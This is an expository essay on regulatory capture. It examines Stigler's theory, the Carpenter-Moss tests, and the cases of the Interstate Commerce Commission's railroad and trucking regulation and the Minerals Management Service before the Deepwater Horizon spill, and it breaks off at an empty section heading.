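# Regulatory capture in three American cases: the Interstate Commerce Commission, the Minerals Management Service and the SEC before 2008

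## What counts as regulatory capture and how it can be shown

Regulatory capture is the process by which an agency set up to serve the public comes to serve the industry it regulates, through that industry's own efforts. Economists, historians and politicians of both American parties use the idea to explain why regulation disappoints, and they cite three federal agencies more often than most. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887, regulated the railroads and later interstate trucking. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), a bureau of the Interior Department, oversaw offshore oil drilling until the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the securities markets, and in the years before the 2008 financial crisis it also supervised the largest Wall Street investment banks.

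The ICC became a standard example of capture because of its age and the scholars who studied it. It was the first federal agency to regulate an important sector of the American economy, according to *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), a collection of essays on the economist whose theory dominates the subject. In the 1950s the political scientists Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein made the ICC their model of an agency gone wrong, partly because of an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney predicted that it would come to share the railroads' view. The MMS and the SEC became examples after disasters. After the BP oil spill, a Wall Street Journal columnist wrote that the MMS had "operated as a rubber stamp for BP", and commentators on the left and the right also blamed capture for the financial crisis. Carpenter and Moss (2014) collected such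 verdicts in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* and found that most were plausible but few had been proved.

### Stigler's theory and his rule of inference

Most of these verdicts owe something to *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation, and officials design and run it mainly for the industries' benefit. He was attacking the common view that governments regulate to protect the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. An industry can want four things from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and legally enforced price-fixing. Cash attracts newcomers who want a share of it, so a strong industry tends to prefer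 a barrier to entry. This lets existing firms collect a rent, meaning income above what a competitive market would pay.

A democracy can grant an industry such a benefit because each voter loses little by it. By Stigler's figures, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 for each of some 200 million people. Hardly anyone will study oil policy over $25, let alone change their vote, but a refiner with millions at stake will, and it can offer a political party the votes and money it needs.

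The logic is strong, but Stigler's evidence for it was thin. It came from two small statistical studies, one of state limits on truck weights and one of occupational licensing. In the licensing study, he tested whether states had licensed each of eleven occupations earlier where it had more members and where more of them worked in large cities. Nine of the 22 coefficients were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected. He himself called the results "not robust".

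Later critics disputed Stigler's words "as a rule". In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal rulemaking from the White House between 2009 and 2012, calls the claim false. He cites, among other counterexamples, the 2014 requirement for rearview cameras in new cars, which car makers strenuously opposed and which officials expected to cost more than $600 million a year. Daniel Carpenter replies in the same volume that Stigler had whole regimes of entry control in mind, and that a list of exceptions does not refute the strong cases. But Carpenter also notes that the drug companies with the most to gain from the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fought both of them. Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory in the 1970s, now defends the narrower claim that industries often resist new regulation, but that once it exists, officials will hear and heed them. That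 claim is much easier to believe, but it falls short of capture, since an industry can influence a policy that still serves the public.

Stigler's more lasting legacy may be a rule of method from a 1975 note. Official statements of a policy's goals can mislead, he argued, so researchers should work out who gained and who lost, and "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". The economist Roger Noll criticized this approach in 1989 because every regulation redistributes income and therefore has winners, so a researcher who looks for winners and for organizations that represent them is almost certain to find some.

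Suppose an agency requires every sawmill company to fit blade guards and train its staff to use them, at a cost of $500,000 a year whatever the company's size. That is 1% of sales for a company with sales of $50 million and 5% for a rival with sales of $10 million. If both had been earning a profit of 6% on sales, the large company now earns 5% and the small one 1%. The small one puts off buying new machinery, loses customers and eventually sells the business. The large company has benefited, though it never lobbied or met the agency and may well have complained about the cost. A researcher who followed Stigler's rule would conclude that the agency had meant to protect the large company.

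If the large company's lawyers had instead drafted the rule, knowing what it would do to the rival, every figure in the example would be the same. We could tell the two cases apart only with evidence about how the agency came to write the rule.

The economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas made this inference from real data. They reported in 1987 that workplace-safety and environmental rules weighed more heavily on small firms and on Southern industries, and concluded that regulation had become a "predatory device". But Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) uses a mathematical model to show that an agency nobody has captured can produce a similar pattern. In the model, a regulator decides whether to approve each new product now or wait for more evidence. It has seen more products from older firms, so it is less uncertain about those firms, which gives them a steady advantage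 in its decisions.

Stigler said it would count against his theory if a group with more to gain and lower costs of political action lost to a group with less to gain and higher costs. This is a real test if the researcher measures stakes and costs before looking at who won. Carpenter and Moss complain that far too much of the later work set out to confirm the theory rather than test it.

### Three tests

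Carpenter and Moss proposed a stricter definition. Capture occurs when the rules for an industry, or the way officials apply them, repeatedly serve that industry at the public's expense, and do so "by the intent and action of the industry itself". (They allow that a labor union or another interest could do the same.) It follows that anyone who alleges capture has three things to show:

1. An account of the public interest that is definite enough for others to dispute it and perhaps prove it wrong.
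2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry.
3. Action by the industry, with intent, that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The sawmill rule does not count as regulatory capture in either version of the story. In the first, the large company did nothing. In the second, it schemed to get the rule for a bad reason, but if the guards prevent enough injuries to justify their cost, the rule has not moved policy away from the public interest.

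The public interest is hard to define. Carpenter and Moss leave open whether it should be judged by the repeated decisions of voters and their representatives or by an economist's count of costs and benefits. Karthik Ramanna, another contributor to the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, doubts that Americans now share enough beliefs for any definition to settle the matter. Officials who go easy on tobacco companies may be serving the industry, or they may think that adults should be free to smoke. The law professor James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, warns that a bad outcome does not prove a bad policy, because a reasonable risk can turn out badly. A fair test is whether the policy went against the public interest as people could have known it at the time. This matters for the MMS and the SEC because their critics mostly wrote after the catastrophes.

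The requirement to show intent and action is the most distinctive part of the standard and the part accusers most often skip. Some show only that the industry had a motive, but nearly every regulated firm has a motive to bend the rules its way, so motive cannot distinguish captured agencies from others. Other accusers show only that the industry benefited, which Carpenter and Moss call "deeply insufficient." An industry can gain by coincidence, through an agency's mistakes or gradual drift, or as a byproduct of a rule that serves everyone.

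They admit that such a high standard may lead them to miss real cases, but they accept the risk because they think false alarms are far more common. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, provides some support for that view. He examined 41 Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents and found that participants who lost a policy fight were more likely to call the process captured. Carpenter has since wondered whether scholars should stop using the word.

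Still, a standard that requires proof of intent will miss discreet firms more often than careless ones. Ramanna observes that few firms are stupid enough to buy favors in a way that prosecutors or economists can detect. Where nobody has been able to search the files, a verdict of "not shown" is weak evidence against capture.

These tests are hard to pass in practice. Carpenter and Moss think the case that comes closest is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a now-defunct agency that decided which airlines could fly which routes. Stigler noted in 1971 that the board had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Critics widely argued that this did not serve the public. At Senate hearings in 1975, Donald Baker, a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department, blamed the way the board had used its discretion and said that regulatory agencies had generally favored the firms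 they were supposed to regulate. Critics had therefore made all three of the necessary claims. But a remark about what agencies generally do is weak evidence of what the airlines did to obtain the board's decisions, and Carpenter and Moss conclude that on industry action and intent "the proof remains elusive".

### Kinds of capture and their remedies

Huntington, Bernstein and Stigler worried about what Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture, in which regulation shields existing firms from competitors and keeps prices up. Carpenter and Moss distinguish this from corrosive capture, in which an industry gets the rules or their enforcement weakened. It would be entry-barrier capture if the sawmill companies induced the agency to refuse licenses to new mills, and corrosive capture if they induced it to stop checking the blade guards. The classic complaint against the ICC is of entry-barrier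 capture, while the complaints against the MMS and the SEC are mostly of corrosive capture, so evidence for one kind does not establish the other.

Capture also varies in degree. Suppose that the guards prevent injuries worth $10 million a year and cost the mills a total of $6 million, for a net gain of $4 million. The mills then persuade the agency to skip half its inspections, and the net gain falls to $1 million. This is weak capture, because the public has lost something but is still better off than with no rule. If the agency also shuts out new mills, and higher lumber prices cost buyers $3 million, the public is $2 million worse off than with no regulation, and the capture is strong. The degree of capture depends on the harm to the public, not on the officials' intentions. An agency that cares only about the industry can still be only weakly captured if its rules leave the public better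 off. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and the agencies their contributors studied were far from completely captured.

The familiar ways for an industry to influence its regulator include campaign money, threats of political or legal retaliation, and the revolving door (the movement of staff between an agency and the firms it regulates). Kwak adds cultural capture, in which regulators come to share the industry's outlook without any bribe or threat. This can happen because people tend to trust members of their own group, defer to those of higher status and listen to those in their social circle. For example, an official may meet with a bank's lawyer who went to the same law school, earns several times as much as he does and has children at the same school as his.

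Experiments support the idea that people favor members of their own group and people with higher status. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another study, players proposing how to split a sum of money offered more to people labeled "stars" after a trivia quiz, even though the labels were in effect random.

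None of this shows why a particular agency wrote a particular rule. An official who agrees with the banks may have been swayed by their lawyer's status or by her arguments, and no one can rerun the decision with a different lawyer. Kwak accepts that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture determined the outcome. Carpenter and Moss make no allowance for this difficulty. They count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harmed the public and firms deliberately worked to bring it about for their own benefit. Kwak acknowledges that much of what he describes may therefore be real influence but not capture in the strict sense.

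The kind of capture matters most in choosing a remedy. Where an agency keeps newcomers out and prices high, taking away its power over entry and prices may cure the problem, because the industry was using that power. Where an industry has weakened safety inspections, deregulation would remove the protection that remains. For severe corrosion, Carpenter and Moss suggest replacing the whole framework with one that binds firms more effectively. Where capture of either kind is weak, outright repeal loses whatever good the regulation was still doing.

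Carpenter and Moss fault Stigler for moving too quickly from finding capture to arguing for deregulation, but his 1971 article ends by suggesting what it would take to change the ICC. Stigler wrote that economists had denounced the commission's favors to the railroads so often that the charge was a cliché, and that they might as well have criticized a grocery chain for selling groceries. To get a different commission, he argued, reformers would have to change its political support and reward the commissioners for something other than serving the carriers.

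## The Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads and the truckers

Critics who call the ICC a captured agency may mean that Congress created it for the railroads in 1887, that the railroads won it over after the First World War, or that it ran a trucking cartel from 1935 on. These claims rest on different evidence, and any one of them could be true without the others.

### Whether Congress created the ICC for the railroads

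In the 1880s several railroads competed for freight between big cities such as Chicago and New York, but many small towns had only one line and paid high rates. Farmers and merchants pressed their states to regulate the railroads. In October 1886 the Supreme Court ruled in the Wabash case that states could not regulate interstate railroad traffic, and about three months later Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act. Huntington's *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952) credits the act to these farmers and merchants (marasmus is a wasting disease).

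The historian Gabriel Kolko reversed this account in a 1965 book. The railroads had tried to fix prices among themselves, but their agreements kept collapsing. Kolko argued that they welcomed a federal regulator to get the stable rates and profits they had failed to secure on their own, and that they expected to influence it more easily than they could the states. He called them "the most important single advocates of federal regulation". He conceded that they had not started the movement for regulation and could not have passed a law without shippers' support, but thought they could always find some shippers to speak for them.

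In an 1884 letter quoted in American Heritage's *R.I.P., ICC*, a vice president of the Pennsylvania Railroad wrote that most railroads "would be delighted" if a commission set rates that assured them dividends of 6%. The act did not guarantee such dividends. It required "reasonable and just" rates without defining them, and it banned pooling, the sharing of traffic or revenue that cartels use to discourage members from undercutting one another. The new commission could not set rates or even suspend them during an investigation, according to a Cato Institute article (2015), and the courts blocked its attempts to do more.

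Kolko also applies his thesis to later laws, including the Elkins Act of 1903, which suppressed the secret discounts that railroads gave to favored shippers. Harbeson (1967) disputes his reading of that act. He accepts that railroads could hold prices up more easily without the discounts, and that their earnings rose. But he says nobody had shown that published rates rose significantly or that earnings became unreasonable.

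Economists have taken most interest in the 1887 act's rule about short hauls. It barred a railroad from charging more for a shorter haul than for a longer one that included it, over the same line in the same direction. The rule could have helped the railroads as well as the small towns it appears to protect.

Suppose a railroad runs from Chicago to New York through a town that no other line serves. Rivals hold its Chicago rate to $5 a ton. The town's shippers have no other choice and pay $8, though their freight travels half as far. The railroad hauls 100,000 tons a year from each place and collects $1.3 million. Under the rule, the town's rate can be no higher than Chicago's. If competition keeps the Chicago rate from rising, the town's rate must fall to $5 and the railroad collects only $1 million.

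But the rule also makes a price war more expensive. Matching a rival's $1 cut in the Chicago rate used to cost the railroad $100,000 a year. Now it must cut the town's rate too, which doubles the cost. Every railroad with captive towns along its line has the same reason to avoid cutting rates, so Chicago rates may rise gradually without any agreement. If both rates settle at $7 and tonnage stays the same, the town's shippers save $1 a ton, Chicago's shippers pay $2 more, and the railroad collects $1.4 million. At any common rate below $6.50, the railroad would earn more without the rule.

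Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987), in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, derived this ambiguity in a formal model. Short-haul rates fell after the act and long-haul rates rose, but those changes alone cannot show whether railroads gained overall. The economists therefore examined share prices from 1884 to 1888 for one group of coal-mining companies, which were major short-haul shippers, and five groups of railroads. They looked for gains that general market and economic conditions could not explain, both in the months around the Wabash ruling and in April and May 1887, when the ICC began to interpret the short-haul rule.

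Over the two events together, the coal companies gained 15.8% and the railroad groups between 2.3% and 13.1%, though the gains were statistically clear for only two of the five. The southern railroads, which had the most successful cartel, gained the most of any railroad group. If the act had worked by rescuing failed cartels, the railroads whose cartels kept breaking down should have gained the most instead. Gilligan and colleagues concluded that the act was a bargain that served both railroads and short-haul shippers.

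There are reasons to be careful with this result. Five groups are very few for comparing one kind of railroad with another. The Wabash ruling also freed railroads from state regulation, which by itself could have raised their share prices, though not those of the coal companies. The political scientists Poole and Rosenthal point out that votes in Congress cannot isolate the ruling's effect, because it came between the two House votes and changed both the bill and the alternative to it. *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice* (1989), a later version of the three economists' work, reported that the ICC's early interpretations of the short-haul rule had reversed some of the railroads' gains. That is still consistent with a bargain between several interests, but it casts doubt on the idea that the railroads profited through the short-haul rule.

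*Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation* (Prager 1989) gives Kolko's side some support. It found that the act raised railroad share prices significantly and that court decisions weakening the ICC in the 1890s lowered them. Investors apparently thought that railroads were better off with a stronger commission. But *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data* (Binder 1985) tried the method on twenty major regulatory changes since 1887 and found that it had little ability to detect their effects, partly because investors usually see a change coming. Even a perfect measurement would show only who benefited from the act, not who got it passed.

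### Whether the railroads won it over later

The most famous evidence for a later conversion is Richard Olney's letter of 1892. In it he urged the railroads to accept the commission because it would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people" and protect the railroads from harsher laws. The ICC was then five years old and losing in court. The letter shows that a shrewd adviser saw how the railroads might use the commission, but it cannot show that the commission later let itself be used.

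For the next quarter century the ICC mostly disappointed him. The Hepburn Act of 1906 gave it the power to set maximum rates, and in 1910 the eastern railroads asked it for a 10% increase. Louis Brandeis, the shippers' lawyer and a future Supreme Court justice, replied that better management would save them $1 million a day. The ICC turned the railroads down in 1911, and over the next several years it refused further requests or granted a small part of them. Substantial relief came only in March 1918. Wilson Quarterly's *Killing the Railroads*, a summary of a 1997 article by Phillip Longman, links this policy to the desperate finances of many large railroads by the mid-1910s.

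Huntington based his argument on this history. He reasoned that an agency needs political allies to keep its powers and budget, and that before the war the ICC had found them among farmers and shippers. Once it had ended the worst abuses, shippers lost interest, and farmers lost influence as the country urbanized. The commission therefore turned to the railroads for support and gave them favorable decisions in return.

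Huntington had plenty of evidence that the railroads supported the ICC. Railroad officials praised the commission before Congress and in the trade press, and one of their lawyers wrote a book to show how well it had done its job. In 1950 the president proposed to centralize administrative authority at several commissions, including the ICC, under chairmen he would appoint. Railroad witnesses and their allies dominated the hearings, and the Senate blocked the plan for the ICC by 66 votes to 13. Five days later it let similar plans for two other commissions stand. Huntington concluded that the railroads had saved the ICC. But he records in a footnote that the Senate also blocked the plan for the Federal Communications Commission on the same day as the ICC vote, by 50 votes to 23. He attributes this to senators' wish to look consistent.

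The antitrust exemption of 1948 is better evidence, because the railroads won a change in policy. They set rates jointly through rate bureaus, which the Justice Department considered illegal price-fixing. From 1941 the railroads campaigned to move antitrust enforcement over carriers from the department to the ICC. Congress gave them most of what they wanted in the Reed-Bulwinkle Act, passed over President Truman's veto, which let the ICC exempt rate bureaus from the antitrust laws. The commission had long shared the railroads' view that joint rate-setting was desirable. Of the eleven major antitrust proceedings that the Justice Department brought against ICC-regulated carriers between 1935 and 1948, only one, against a truckers' rate bureau, began with information from the commission.

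Huntington's main evidence that the ICC's decisions favored the railroads is the level of freight rates. From 1924 through 1929 the ICC kept rates at about 165% of their 1913 level, while wholesale prices had fallen back to about 140% of theirs. By 1932 wholesale prices were more than 30% below their 1929 level, but "emergency" increases had left freight rates slightly higher. Huntington called the gap between freight rates and wholesale prices the price of railroad support.

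That goes too far. The Transportation Act of 1920 had ordered the ICC to set rates that would give the railroads as a whole a fair return on their capital, so higher rates may show that the ICC was obeying Congress. Regulated prices also tend to lag behind other prices, as Huntington himself notes, so they stay up when other prices are falling. The choice of 1913 as the starting point also matters, because the railroads said the ICC was holding their rates too low at the time. The gap had closed by 1950.

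In a published exchange the following year, Charles Morgan, a research analyst at the ICC, objected that nobody could say whether a rate increase "favored" the railroads without asking why the commission had granted it. He argued that refusing an increase does the public no good if a railroad needs the money to provide adequate service. He also listed the railroads' complaints against the ICC, including that it was too generous in granting operating rights to truckers. Huntington replied in *The ICC Re-Examined* that a few quarrels did not outweigh general support, which is fair. He added that his propositions were about whom the ICC's actions affected, not whether those actions were wise. This answers Morgan, but it means that Huntington did not try to show a loss to the public.

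Revell (2000), in *Cooperation, Capture, and Autonomy*, goes further and disputes that the ICC was captured in the 1920s at all. He studied cases about whether railroads had to share their tracks and terminals with rivals, and argues that the commission's own procedures and precedents shielded it from outside pressure. In 1928, when the industry had supposedly captured it, the commission made one railroad keep sharing twelve miles of main line with a competitor. In another such case, in 1922, the most pro-railroad opinion came from a commissioner appointed by the progressive President Wilson. A few terminal cases cannot settle how the ICC treated rates, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that it steadily gave in to the railroads.

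### Whether it ran a cartel in trucking

Trucks carried little freight between cities until after 1925, but the railroads soon saw them as a threat and sought help from state governments before going to the federal government. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Stigler used these limits in the first of his two statistical studies. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where highways were better, and where railroads had longer average hauls and so faced less competition from trucks. All three relationships were statistically significant.

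The damage heavy trucks do to poor roads could explain the link with highways. But it doesn't explain a rule in Texas and Louisiana that let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railroad station, and just 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the railroad. The stations a truck serves don't affect how much it damages the road.

The railroads also led the campaign for federal control of trucking. In its 1932 annual report, the ICC acknowledged that there was almost no demand for regulation to protect shippers from high trucking charges, but it endorsed regulation anyway. "The demand has been chiefly from the railroads," it wrote, and they wanted minimum rates rather than maximum ones. According to Huntington, railroad representatives helped draft the legislation, while farm groups, most industrial shippers and the great majority of truckers opposed it. A group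 of long-haul truckers favored it from the start, but the American Trucking Associations supported it only after hearing that a separate bureau within the ICC would regulate them, a promise the commission later broke. In a rival account from the Cato Institute, truckers themselves sought the law after the courts struck down the New Deal's system of industry cartels. Both accounts may be right if truckers changed their minds late in the campaign.

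In an entry for Econlib, an online reference work, the economist Thomas Gale Moore describes how the Motor Carrier Act of 1935 worked. A trucker needed a certificate of public convenience and necessity, which specified the goods it could carry and the routes it could use. Firms already in business could get one by documenting their past service, but a newcomer had little chance if any existing carrier objected. Even when nobody offered the service, the ICC would turn the newcomer down if a certified trucker said it would like to provide it. Truckers also had to file their rates 30 days in advance. Any rival could inspect and protest the rates, and the ICC normally suspended a rate under protest. After 1948, truckers were exempt from the antitrust laws when they set rates jointly.

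Stigler observed that the number of licensed carriers fell steadily while the freight they hauled grew immensely, and that the ICC received more than 5,000 applications for new certificates each year. In its defense, the ICC said it approved over 80% of them. But Kafoglis explains in *A Paradox of Regulated Trucking* that the approvals were mostly for narrow rights, such as serving one new plant, that no other trucker contested. Anyone who wanted to compete directly usually had to buy an existing certificate.

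The prices of these certificates are some of the best evidence of rents. If a certificate lets its owner earn $10,000 a year more than the same trucks would earn in a competitive market, and investors want a return of 10%, it is worth about $100,000. In a competitive industry it would be worth almost nothing. Kafoglis examined 43 certificates that were sold without any other assets between 1967 and 1971. The sellers had paid a total of $776,800 for them and received $3,844,100, a gain of 13% a year after inflation. The sample is small and includes only certificates that found a buyer. Some of the value also came from fixing a problem the rules had created, since a trucker might buy a certificate just to make a roundabout route more direct. Still, Moore reports that certificates once worth hundreds of thousands of dollars were worth close to zero after 1980.

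The reforms also let economists measure how trucking firms and their drivers had shared the rents. *The Incidence of Regulatory Rents in the Motor Carrier Industry* (Rose, 1985) found that announcements of deregulation cut the market's estimate of trucking firms' profits by an amount equal to 8% to 19% of the firms' total value. *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation* (Rose, 1987) estimated that union drivers' wage advantage over nonunion drivers fell from 50% to less than 30%, and that union workers had been taking more than two-thirds of the industry's rents.

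That share may be too high. Hirsch (1993), in *Trucking Deregulation and Labor Earnings*, also found that the union advantage shrank, but the advantage was far smaller when he followed the same workers over time. Part of the gap may therefore have reflected differences between drivers or jobs. Liu (2021) studied states that deregulated trucking within their borders in the 1980s and estimated that this cut drivers' wages by 7.64%.

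Shippers paid for these rents, though it is hard to say exactly how much. Figures in Rose's *An Economic Assessment of Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation* (1988) show that large common carriers, the truckers that served the general public, earned 14% less per ton-mile in 1984 than in 1978, after inflation. But the same figure had already fallen by 18% between 1970 and 1978, mostly before the reforms began. Rose also describes a study with a cleaner comparison, which found that rates at ten Florida firms fell by 15% after the state deregulated trucking within its borders in 1980, allowing for fuel prices and the type of shipment. Moore notes that Congress had exempted fresh poultry from the rules but not cooked poultry, which cost nearly 50% more to ship.

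### How the cartel ended

Mabley and Strack's *Deregulation* reports that the trucking industry was largely happy with regulation before 1980. President Ford appointed several commissioners who favored competition, President Carter appointed more, and the ICC itself began to deregulate the industry, issuing a series of rulings in 1978 and 1979 that made entry easier. The American Trucking Associations and the Teamsters, the drivers' union, fought back at hearings, in Congress and in lawsuits against the ICC. Congress then passed the Motor Carrier Act of 1980, which wrote most of the commission's reforms into law but limited some others. By 1985 there were more than 33,000 interstate trucking firms, up from 16,000 ten years earlier.

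An essay in ProMarket suggests that events like these quickly overtook Stigler's theory. The defeat of the truckers and the Teamsters looks like the kind of upset he had said would count against it. But their opponents included Sears, DuPont, Lever Brothers and small truckers who wanted to enter the industry, not just scattered consumers. The industry was also divided, since many members of its own association expected to gain from looser rules. The episode does show that a captured agency need not stay captured, since two presidents changed the ICC's direction within a few years, largely by choosing different commissioners.

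By then, the railroads wanted looser regulation. The ICC had served their interests poorly, if at all, in the 1970s. Early in that decade they earned an average return of 2.2% on shareholders' equity, and the ICC was capping their rates and making it hard for them to merge or to abandon unprofitable lines. They lobbied for the Staggers Act of 1980, which loosened those controls, against the objections of electric utilities that feared higher rates for coal. From 1975 to 1985 the railroads' revenue per ton-mile fell by 21% after inflation, but their operating income rose by over 160%.

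The ICC closed on December 31, 1995. This says little about capture, because most of the protection it had given truckers was already gone.

### How far each claim meets the three tests

The claim of capture is weakest for 1887. The railroads took part in the bargaining and investors thought they had gained, but so did shippers in small towns, and nobody has shown that the public as a whole lost. A shift in federal policy is also hard to find, since there was no earlier federal regulator for the railroads to win over.

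The claim that the commission was converted later has more support. The antitrust exemption was a clear departure from a defined public interest, the law against price-fixing, and the railroads campaigned for it for seven years. But Congress passed the exemption, so the railroads' most important victory was over legislators rather than the commission. The shift on freight rates is also clear, but Congress had ordered much of it, and the harm to the public is unproven.

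Trucking is the strongest case. The results of deregulation supported critics' claim that controls on entry had raised prices. The railroads' part in obtaining the law is well documented, though they wanted to restrain truckers, not to enrich them. Existing truckers openly tried to keep newcomers out, and when they objected to an application, the ICC normally rejected it. This is entry-barrier capture, and probably of the strong kind, because trucking has no large economies of scale that might justify limiting entry, and shippers did better without the limits. The main doubt concerns safety, which supporters of the 1935 act had given as a reason for it and which Rose still listed in 1988 among the public's worries about deregulated trucking.

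## The Minerals Management Service and the Deepwater Horizon spill

Interior Secretary James Watt created the MMS in 1982, mainly to improve the collection of royalties, the share of the value of production that oil companies owe when they drill on federal property. The US Geological Survey had collected royalties through 11 regional offices, and an outside commission accused it of missing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Watt also made the new bureau responsible for leasing the seabed to oil companies and regulating the safety of their drilling. In *Reform in Real Time*, the public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan finds that the plan had broad support. Critics mostly asked why the MMS had not taken over onshore leasing as well.

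By 2010 the agency had about 1,600 employees. Mulligan's *Case Study* (2011) reports that some 900 of them worked in the offshore program, and that the agency had revenue of $13 billion a year and 40 million acres under lease. Michael Bromwich, who ran the agency's successor after the spill, told Congress that the old agency had about 58 inspectors for more than 3,000 rigs and other facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Bromwich in the spotlight*. The number of producing Gulf wells in more than 1,000 feet of water had grown from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009.

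### The blowout and what the MMS had approved

On April 20, 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing Macondo, an exploratory well for BP in 5,000 feet of water off Louisiana. Oil and gas surged up the well and exploded. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before BP capped the well in July. That was roughly 40 times the total spilled by all drilling in federal waters from 1975 through 2009.

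President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill to investigate. It traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, by Halliburton, which had cemented the well, and by Transocean, which owned the rig. These mistakes revealed such poor risk management that the commissioners doubted the safety culture of the whole industry. They also found federal oversight weak.

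The MMS approved BP's exploration plan in 2009 without requiring a detailed environmental review. It later approved several changes to the well's design, some of which a congressional committee thought might have made a blowout more likely. On April 16, 2010, it approved BP's procedure for temporary abandonment, which means sealing a well so that another rig can return to it later. BP wanted to set a cement plug more than 3,000 feet below the seabed, far deeper than usual. The crew would first replace the drilling mud above that depth with seawater, which is much lighter. Without the weight of that mud, the well depended on the cement at its bottom to hold back the oil and gas, and that cement failed.

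An MMS official approved the procedure the day BP submitted it. The National Commission called the review "cursory" and could not establish what, if anything, the official had done to check that the procedure was as safe as using a shallower plug. The Commission partly blamed the regulations, which contained little about such procedures, and partly the agency, which had not made up for this with training or better processes. Like the agency, BP reviewed the original design more carefully than later decisions. An official might approve a risky plan because of loyalty to the industry, overwork or inexperience, so the approval alone cannot show capture.

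### The case for capture

Carrigan (2014), in *Captured by Disaster?*, grants that the MMS looks at first glance like perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history. Much of that impression comes from a scandal in the royalty-in-kind program, which Interior's inspector general reported on in September 2008. The program's staff, about 50 people in the MMS's revenue division in Colorado, accepted royalties in oil and gas instead of cash. During the first half of the 2000s, nine of the 19 employees under investigation accepted gifts from the industry, including trips, parties and event tickets, and two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. These employees did not regulate drilling, so their conduct is evidence about how the MMS handled royalties rather than safety.

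A second report, which the inspector general released in May 2010, is more relevant because it concerned safety inspectors. It covered conduct at the district office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, mostly before 2007. Inspectors there had accepted meals, hunting and fishing trips and football tickets from companies they regulated. One inspected four of a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with it, and reported no violations. Gift-taking declined after the MMS fired a senior official in 2007 for accepting gifts. The Lake Charles office did not oversee Macondo, which belonged to the New Orleans district, but the report shows that the misconduct reached the regulatory side of the agency.

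The revolving door between the MMS and the industry also included the agency's directors. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, a statement to Congress by the head of a watchdog group, notes that two former MMS directors had gone on to lead the offshore industry's trade association. Their example gave later directors a reason to stay on good terms with the industry, though the testimony does not identify any decision that this incentive changed.

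A safety rule that the industry managed to weaken would be better evidence of capture. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017) argues that this happened, and reports that the MMS adopted at least 78 industry-written standards as federal regulations. Adopting such standards can be reasonable, because the companies' engineers often know the equipment best, and regulators in many fields borrow private standards. But an agency with few engineers of its own will have trouble noticing when a standard is too weak.

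The Union of Concerned Scientists also reports that the MMS halved how often companies had to test their blowout preventers, after hearing the industry's claims. A blowout preventer is a tall stack of valves on top of the well, with blades that are supposed to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well as a last resort. For example, if a rig costs $500,000 a day and each test stops work for half a day, testing every two weeks instead of every week saves 26 tests and $6.5 million a year, but a fault can go unnoticed for two weeks instead of one. The companies had an obvious interest in the change, but whether it harmed the public depends on how often the equipment fails and what other safeguards the crew has.

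A study the MMS commissioned in 2004 reported that only three of 14 new rigs had been shown to have blowout preventers with blades that could cut their pipe under deepwater pressures. The agency's rules already required companies to submit evidence that the blades would work, but the MMS engineer who approved BP's drilling permit testified in May 2010 that he had not asked for it. According to a statement at a 2010 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, the MMS had left companies "essentially on the honor system". Macondo's blowout preventer failed to seal the well, though investigators later found that the pipe had buckled out of the blades' path, a different problem from blades that are too weak.

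The best-documented dispute was over safety management systems, companies' plans for finding and controlling hazards, including human error. The MMS and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the main oil trade association, had worked on these since the early 1990s, but the agency left them voluntary. In 2006 it asked for comments on whether to require them. Eight commenters responded, according to the rule the agency proposed in 2009, *Safety and Environmental Management Systems*. One opposed any requirement. Three also preferred voluntary plans, but said that if the MMS insisted, it should require only four elements. The other four wanted all twelve elements of the API's recommended practice.

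The MMS proposed making four elements of the American Petroleum Institute's (API) safety practice mandatory. BP wrote in September 2009 that it did not support the proposal and that the voluntary programs were working well. The final rule, published on October 15, 2010, six months after the blowout, made the full practice mandatory (Federal Register 2010). Carrigan agrees that only the spill prompted this change.

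The delay may have contributed to workers' deaths. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters. The law professor Weaver notes that the National Commission thought differences in regulation were the most likely explanation. A comparison of whole regions cannot isolate the effect of one rule, but it suggests that the voluntary programs worked less well than BP believed.

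The waived environmental reviews are weaker evidence of capture, because Congress had made thorough review difficult. The MMS exempted hundreds of Gulf drilling plans a year, not just BP's, but federal law gave it only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan, which is too short for a detailed study.

### Whether the MMS was following political orders

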